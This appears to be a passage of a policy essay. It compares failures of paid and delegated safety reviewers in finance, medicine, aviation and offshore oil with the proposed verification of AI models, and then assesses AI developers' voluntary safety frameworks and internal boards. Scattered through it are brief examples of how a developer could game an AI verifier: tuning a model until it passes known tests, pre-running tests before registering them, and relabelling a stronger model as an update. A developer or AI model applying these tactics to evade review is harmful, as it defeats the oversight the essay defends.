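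This design isolates the effect of payment fairly well. S&P was the same agency before and after, and any general change in bond quality should have affected Moody's ratings too. But S&P chose when to switch, and nobody had an independent measure of each bond's true risk comparable to the colleges' measurements of each chimney's smoke. The higher ratings could have been more accurate, because an issuer who pays an agency may also tell it more. There is some evidence that agencies charging issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to those still charging investors.

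The closest equivalent in AI is a verifier that the developer pays. It might approve more models because it wants to keep its client, or because the client has shown it reassuring evidence that outsiders haven't seen. To tell which, a regulator would have to compare the verifier's predictions with the approved models' later record, not just count approvals. This comparison works only for common faults.

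Raters may still be biased when the users of a rating pay for it instead. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) finds preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the position of the investor who pays them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Similarly, a hospital group that has built its services around an AI model might want a favourable review as much as the developer does.

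### Top ratings before the 2008 crisis

Who paid the rating agency had a modest effect on the ratings of ordinary bonds in the 1970s. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies made much larger errors on *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or other debts and sells claims on them in layers, called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, so it can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if many of the loans are risky. The seller wants this tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it.

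*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the results of the rating agency's own model. The agency frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model supported, and these adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA tranche. In the 2009 working version, for the fifth of CDOs with the weakest model results, the model supported a AAA rating for about 43 per cent of the CDO, while the agency gave that rating to about 69 per cent. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

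The agency also applied its model leniently. Until April 2007, 91 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next category down. Griffin and Tang calculate that, with both problems taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three categories lower.

An AI reviewer would have to make similar adjustments, because no set of tests covers everything in a safety case and somebody must judge the rest. The adjustments to the ratings predicted trouble, although judgement can improve on a formal method. Researchers could discover this only because they had both the model's result and the final rating. An AI review body with limited discretion could allow the same check by publishing its standard test results with its verdict.

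*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of one agency that had roughly the same expertise but different financial incentives. The ratings department assessed new CDOs, and the surveillance department monitored them after the sale. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded later. Neither changes in the underlying loans nor the market's collapse in 2007 explains the difference. An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement by having a second team, with no role in winning contracts, repeat some of its assessments.

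These studies can't prove that fees caused the lenient ratings. Issuers paid in every case, so there is no group of similar CDOs with a different payer, and some analysts may have shared the optimism of the boom. The studies do offer evidence about competition between agencies. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches rated AAA by only one. If agencies were honest and issuers merely shopped for the best opinion, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, since the second agency might have refused. Agencies also raised their ratings when a competitor made more lenient assumptions.

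Forcing developers to publish every verdict would therefore not be enough to protect a market of competing AI verifiers. This would stop developers from hiding bad verdicts, but the verifiers may already have relaxed their standards to match the most lenient one. Griffin and Tang note that CDO issuers could also use the agencies' rating software for free, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. An AI developer with a copy of the verifier's tests could likewise keep adjusting its model until it passed.

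### Drug trials and their sponsors

Gujarat's auditors and the rating agencies wrote their own reports, but in many drug trials the company that makes the drug designs the study, collects the data and analyses the results, much as an AI developer does when it runs the tests in its own safety case. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has examined whether such trials favour their sponsors. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an early edition of the review, covering 48 studies, found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms. The 2017 edition covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

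Industry-sponsored trials seem more likely to favour the sponsor when industry is their only funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full trial protocol had no clear effect. Results were favourable in 90 per cent of trials with a public protocol and 84 per cent of those without one.

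Nobody assigns sponsors to drugs at random, so these comparisons can't show that sponsors distort results. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier research has convinced it that the drug works, while universities test more doubtful ideas. The company may also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Any of these would make the results of company-funded trials more favourable, but only the first is harmless.

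An AI reviewer who receives a file of successful tests has the same difficulty. The developer may have submitted only its safest models, or only the tests its models passed. To tell which, the reviewer needs to know what else the developer tested.

### Tests registered in advance

In medicine, researchers must register a trial and name its main outcome before they know the results. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best.

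Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The government opened its public trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000.

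If registration caused most of the fall, many of the earlier successes were probably false, despite public funding. Scientists want interesting results even when no company is paying for them, so non-profit AI evaluators would also have reason to register their tests.

But other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. Patients in later trials may already have been taking effective heart drugs, which would have left less room for a new one to help. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* finds that only 33 of 120 such trials showed a significant advantage for the treatment on the main outcome. That is still a higher rate than 2 in 25, but the trials covered different treatments. Registration may well have contributed to the fall, though the comparison can't show by how much.

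Before testing an AI model, a developer could register the exact version, the test questions, the tools and time allowed, the number of attempts and the pass mark. This would stop it from running a test ten times and reporting only the best result. But registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A large heart trial needs years of work and thousands of patients, so it would be hard for a company to run one secretly before registering it. An AI developer can run a test privately overnight and register it the next morning, already knowing the model will pass. To prevent this, a reviewer could draw the questions at random from a collection the developer had never seen, after the developer had submitted a fixed version of the model.

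## Case histories of certifiers and safety-case regulators

The experiments on auditors isolate the effect of who hires and pays them, but they don't show how a review goes wrong from day to day when the engineers, managers and officials involved all believe they want a safe product. Public inquiries can show this because they can obtain internal documents and question the people who wrote them.

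Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often review fails. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has for decades let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. That practice contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, but under it large US airlines also went from early 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident.

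### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers in the United States. It delegates much of the work to *authorised representatives*, employees of the manufacturer who check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets FAA rules. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Boeing paid the representatives and produced most of the evidence they checked.

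The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from this sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two nearly new aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

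The most detailed official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the result.

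In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in the minutes of their meeting that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and an authorised representative agreed to the plan. An AI developer could similarly present a much more capable model as an update to one that a reviewer has already approved.

Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful in March 2016. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed based their decision on the earlier, weaker version, because they didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

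In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not change the design adequately, and the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had a similar problem, as its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

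Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. But much of the failure involved no rule-breaking. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, finds that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

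The FAA also hesitated to ground the MAX. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the plane might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the FAA let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on one. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that makes manufacturers disclose more safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say in which of their employees represent it, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The law kept delegation because the manufacturer's engineers often understand an aircraft better than anyone in government. AI review bodies have the same reason to rely on developers' staff. If they do, those staff need a legal duty to report bad news to the reviewer, and protection when they do so.

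### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel that had overflowed during refuelling reached a very hot pipe. In about 1969, 1979 and 1989, engineers had introduced the design flaws that made this possible.

The Ministry of Defence both used the Nimrods and decided whether they were safe to fly. Between 2001 and 2005 it had a safety case drawn up to identify this kind of hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team in the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation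 of Deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's reports without reading any of them, and the ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as tolerable.

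Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But 30 years without such a fire show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk for the whole fleet was below about one in ten a year, which is consistent with a serious accident every 15 or 20 years.

QinetiQ's client was the ministry, not BAE, so the wish to protect a fee from the manufacturer cannot explain its failure. But the ministry's staff wanted the task finished, and they were working under a target to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. A government-paid AI evaluator could come under the same pressure if ministers wanted to announce that a model had passed.

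The reviewers could have found the problem by asking for a list of the hazards BAE had not resolved. An AI review body could require every safety case to begin with such a list, so that nobody could sign the case without seeing it.

The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and in April 2010 formed the Military Aviation Authority to regulate airworthiness independently (UK MAA, *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave*, 2014). One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the system was safe. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave recommends that a safety case be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system, and warns that a long one written by contractors may go unread.

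### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Haddon-Cave gave that advice at a conference on the 25th anniversary of the Piper Alpha disaster, which had led Britain to make safety cases compulsory offshore. Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed one of its safety valves. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people.

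The Department of Energy could prosecute unsafe operators, and it paid its own inspectors. It was also responsible for oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, some of which led to a successful prosecution of Occidental. But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety, according to the minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). An inspector can check a valve's condition but may not be there when one shift needs to tell the next that the valve is missing.

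The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. In April 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, a regulator with no responsibility for production. Each operator now had to write a safety case for every installation and show that it had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, no installation could legally operate in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

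The regulator's own early assessment, the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), reports a survey of 21 companies by university researchers. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. Compliance cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995. If the regime had prevented one repeat of Piper Alpha, that would be about £8 million for each life saved, before counting the value of the platform.

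The evaluation also reports a substantial reduction in risk, but this estimate comes from figures in a limited number of safety cases that the operators had prepared. Some managers were sceptical of such calculations, and companies often hired outside contractors to do them. British waters have had no disaster on the same scale since 1988, but such disasters were rare before then too. If an AI regulator measured its success by the risk estimates in developers' safety cases, it could report steady progress even if the actual risk were growing.

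### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private companies decide whether many medical devices may go on sale. The maker of a breast implant needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has approved to check manufacturers. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Of these cases, this arrangement is the most similar to the proposed independent verification organisations for AI.

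The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. For years, PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland had to examine PIP's design file and quality-control system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test finished implants or check PIP's purchase records, which would have shown how little approved silicone the company was buying. Surgeons eventually noticed that too many PIP implants were rupturing. France's medical regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, discovered the fraud and stopped sales.

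A British expert review led by Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it did not find that the silicone was toxic. Doctors could see and count ruptures, but the fraud still went undiscovered for years.

TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what the rules required and that PIP had deceived it. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly agreed in 2017, holding that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

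European law now requires surprise visits to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years, along with tests of samples. An AI verifier could look for the equivalent of purchase records, such as electricity and computing bills. These might reveal a training run that the developer had not mentioned, although they would not show what the model had learned.

The stricter European rules also left too few notified bodies to certify medical devices. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates for existing devices, because it feared that hospitals would face shortages.

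### What the failed vetoes had in common

| Case | Who could refuse approval or stop operation | Who produced most of the evidence | Who paid the reviewers | What they missed or did not act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | FAA | Boeing | Boeing, for the staff who did delegated work | A pilot's failure to respond in time |
| Nimrod | Ministry of Defence | BAE Systems | The ministry | Hazards that BAE had left unresolved |
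| Piper Alpha | Department of Energy | Occidental and government inspectors | The government | Poor communication between shifts |
| PIP | TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP | The industrial silicone |

All four reviewers had the legal power to prevent the disaster. They did not use it because they didn't know about the danger or didn't appreciate it, even though people at the company knew the important facts. A stronger veto would therefore have achieved little without better access. Independent pay would not have been enough either, since the government paid the reviewers in two of the cases.

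The reviewers mostly checked compliance with procedures. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality-control system instead of the silicone, and QinetiQ approved reports it had not read. In the MAX and Nimrod cases, people also assumed from the start that the product was safe because an earlier version had flown for decades. This put the burden of proof on whoever had doubts, when a safety case should put it on whoever claims the product is safe.

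Many successful reviewers probably share these features. If nine in ten certifiers rely mainly on the manufacturer's evidence, then about nine in ten failures will involve such evidence, even if relying on it doesn't make failure more likely. The inquiries avoid part of this problem by tracing how a missing fact affected a particular decision. For example, if the FAA had learned about the ten-second test, it would have had a specific reason to question Boeing's assumption about pilots. But the inquiries cannot show how many fatal flaws the same review systems caught.

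### Thalidomide and the power of the FDA

The FDA, the American drug regulator, also relies on evidence from the companies it reviews. But it employs its own doctors and statisticians, and it can demand the raw data and reanalyse them. The companies pay for much of this work through fees, but the law sets these in advance, and a company cannot take its application to a more lenient reviewer.

The FDA's reputation for caution owes much to its review of thalidomide. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug as a sedative. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly ruled that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company contacted her or her superiors about fifty times to press for a decision.

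Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States. The American cases occurred because Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to more than a thousand doctors as an experiment, which did not require the FDA's permission. AI developers could use a similar gap if they were allowed to give unreviewed models to selected customers.

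Kelsey had not predicted that thalidomide would cause birth defects. She was mainly worried about nerve damage in adults and thought the company's evidence was poor. She was right to withhold approval because the company had to prove the drug was safe, and it had not. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Like Kelsey, an AI reviewer may be able to block a dangerous model without identifying the danger, but it will also block some safe models whose developers have written poor safety cases.

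*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, shows the advantage of seeing all the data by comparing the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals had published.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

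In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA, which had the original plans and results, found that 51 per cent had.

A regulator can have access to the data and still be lenient. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statisticians objected and none of its eleven outside advisers had endorsed the main evidence. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a congressional staff report, found that the agency had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, including at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year. In 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug.

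The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's strength comes from its reputation as much as from its legal authority. After newspapers made Kelsey a national hero, politicians had more to lose by attacking the agency, and judges were more willing to defer to its scientists. Companies abandoned doubtful drugs before applying for approval because they expected the FDA to refuse. On this account, reputation can protect a reviewer that has little legal protection.

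The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide strengthened its reputation partly because other countries had allowed the drug, so Americans could see the harm that Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had prevented. An AI review body that blocked a dangerous model would usually have no such proof, and critics could say that the model had been harmless. The proof might come only after a similar model caused damage somewhere else.

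Concern for its reputation can also distort an agency's decisions. Carpenter's account helps explain why the FDA can be slow both to approve a new drug and to act against one it has already approved, since an agency that approves a harmful drug may have to admit its mistake publicly. An AI review body could reduce delays in withdrawing approval by giving those decisions to people who took no part in the original approval.

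### The costs of strict review

A reviewer that fears blame has a reason to ask for more evidence than patients would want, because patients harmed by a bad drug can often be identified, while those who die waiting for a good one usually can't. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 42 a year before the 1962 drug law to 16 a year after it. He concluded that consumers had lost more from the delay and the missing drugs than they had gained in protection.

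The law did not cause all of this decline. Henry Grabowski and colleagues (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were less strict. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Companies in both countries may have been running out of easy discoveries, so the difference between the two declines is a better guide to the effect of the American rules than the total American decline.

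In 1992 Congress introduced fees for drug companies and target dates for the FDA's decisions, and reviews became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access to drugs. Even if every drug later withdrawn as unsafe was approved because of the faster reviews, patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life. This is good evidence that the old reviews were too slow, but not that the FDA should accept weaker evidence.

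Critics of nuclear regulation make a similar complaint. The American company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the final certification in January 2023. An AI model would be obsolete long before the end of such a review. But Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in American reactor construction costs, and traced much of it to problems such as low productivity on building sites.

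The harm from doing without a technology depends on what people use instead. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany closed many of its nuclear plants early and burned more coal and gas. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The German government, not a safety regulator, made that decision, but a regulator that considered only the risks of reactors would have missed those deaths. Blocking a medical AI model might leave patients with overworked doctors who make more mistakes, and a fair review would have to compare the model with those doctors.

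Deadlines meant to prevent delay can make decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than others. An AI review body with a deadline would therefore need enough staff to meet it, and the right to refuse approval if the developer supplied the evidence late.

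A regulator can also approve a product early, with conditions. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on preliminary evidence, provided that the company completes further trials. Some companies took years to do so, since they were already selling the drug. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that these trials be under way before approval. A developer that releases an AI model to a few customers first would have the same incentive to put off the remaining tests, so a reviewer should require those tests to start before any customer has access.

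## What became of developers' own promises and internal boards

The reviewers in those industries at least had the legal power to refuse. AI developers faced no such reviewer when they began to publish safety commitments in 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from American oversight of sentencing software to these voluntary commitments. Rost considers the commitments the weakest in design, although they are the ones that govern the most capable systems.

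### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

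The promise had exceptions from the start, and they grew. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the level's security had to stop. According to Anthropic, the only insiders previously exempted were those working for sophisticated states, while the new version exempted sophisticated insiders in general. Few companies can stop such people, so the change may have been realistic, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

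Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises no delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic itself decides which situation applies.

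The policy's main reason for the change is that a careful developer who paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

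Dropping a promise openly is better than pretending to keep it. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it under that pressure.

The change needed the approval of Anthropic's board, so only the company's own directors could have prevented it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one director contrasting the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to be free.

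A promise that depends on the convictions of the people who made it is weaker once others are in charge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at the company when it made those commitments and thinks it was a mistake to make such specific ones.

If the race is Anthropic's real reason, the company should welcome a veto that binds everyone. Its policy says that third parties should judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, another critic, objects that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have made it very hard for the government to block a model.

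The new wording mattered within nine months. Since 2024 Anthropic had treated a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a threshold that required extra safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told prospective investors it had met the current version of that threshold, at which AI doubles the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model past the threshold without adequate safeguards. The new policy calls for work on security and monitoring, and for an outside review if the company withholds important parts of its risk report. It requires a delay only when the conditions about rivals hold.

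Anthropic has had some success with goals that it does not call binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters almost three months before the target date. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require giving up a release.

### Exit clauses and scorecards

Other developers also made their promises depend on their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Meta's framework of the same year, a model reaches the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely"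 enable a catastrophe, which excludes a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already get elsewhere.

Each clause is reasonable on its own, since a second dangerous model may add little harm. But if every developer sets its standards by what the others do, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their standards.

Two studies have scored developers' promises. One, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined 16 companies that had signed commitments to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The study counts only what companies disclosed, so a zero could mean that a company's security was weak or that it was kept secret. Outsiders can't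 tell which, so they can't check whether the company kept its promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest developer (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median developer | 18% |
| Lowest developer (Cohere) | 8% |
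| A developer that copied the best practice found anywhere in the twelve | 54% |

Independent oversight was one of the weakest areas in the twelve frameworks. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a senior risk officer in detail. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Some commitments had weakened over time without a stated reason.

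The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which one of the study's authors had helped devise. A company may also behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scores did not predict which promises would last. Anthropic scored highest, but it removed its promise to pause a few months later. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but this does little to stop the developer from rewriting the framework first.

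### Boards, trusts and the Oversight Board

Some companies have tried to strengthen their promises by giving power to an internal body. The table includes Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, because it is the best-known attempt by a technology company to create its own independent reviewer.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can remove or defund it | What it has stopped |
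|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in November 2023 | The board itself | Legally, only the board | It dismissed the chief executive, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation | The same board | Unknown; its chair declined to say in 2025 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | All seven co-founders together with a majority of voting shareholders | No publicly known case |
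| Meta's Oversight Board | Its trustees, after Meta helped to choose the first members | Meta, by not renewing its funding | Many decisions about individual posts, but no AI model |

OpenAI's board had strong formal protection from outside pressure. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, investors had no seats, and nobody outside could dismiss a director. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, at a time when many were about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

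A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, so the episode was not a clear test of a safety veto. But a board that blocked a valuable model would need the same employees and investors to accept its decision. The directors also had poor access to information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

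OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. The committee can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. When the Associated Press asked in 2025 whether it had ever done so, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the committee by how it has used this power.

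Anthropic's trust is harder to overrule. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and appoint four of its seven directors, and any one of the seven co-founders could block the trust's abolition. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each co-founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and employees an estimated $232 billion in total. The seven vetoes would protect the trust more if the founders' interests were less alike. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

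The trustees also have little direct say over individual models, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision. But the board and the trust must both approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. This gives the trust a veto when competition makes the company most tempted to go ahead, although the company's managers are mainly the ones who judge how heavily they relied on the argument.

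In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and required its approval of the reviewers. The same version reduced internal scrutiny, because Anthropic now promised to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The trust might use its new powers well, but outsiders have so far seen no refusal or dispute. They can't tell whether Anthropic's managers respect the trust or whether it never asks for anything they would resist.

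Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer public record. Meta pays for it through a trust whose money it cannot take back, and has agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts, since the recommendation was not binding. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board to review the changes. An AI developer could similarly obey a reviewer's rulings on individual models while still setting the safety standards itself.

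### The pauses of 2026

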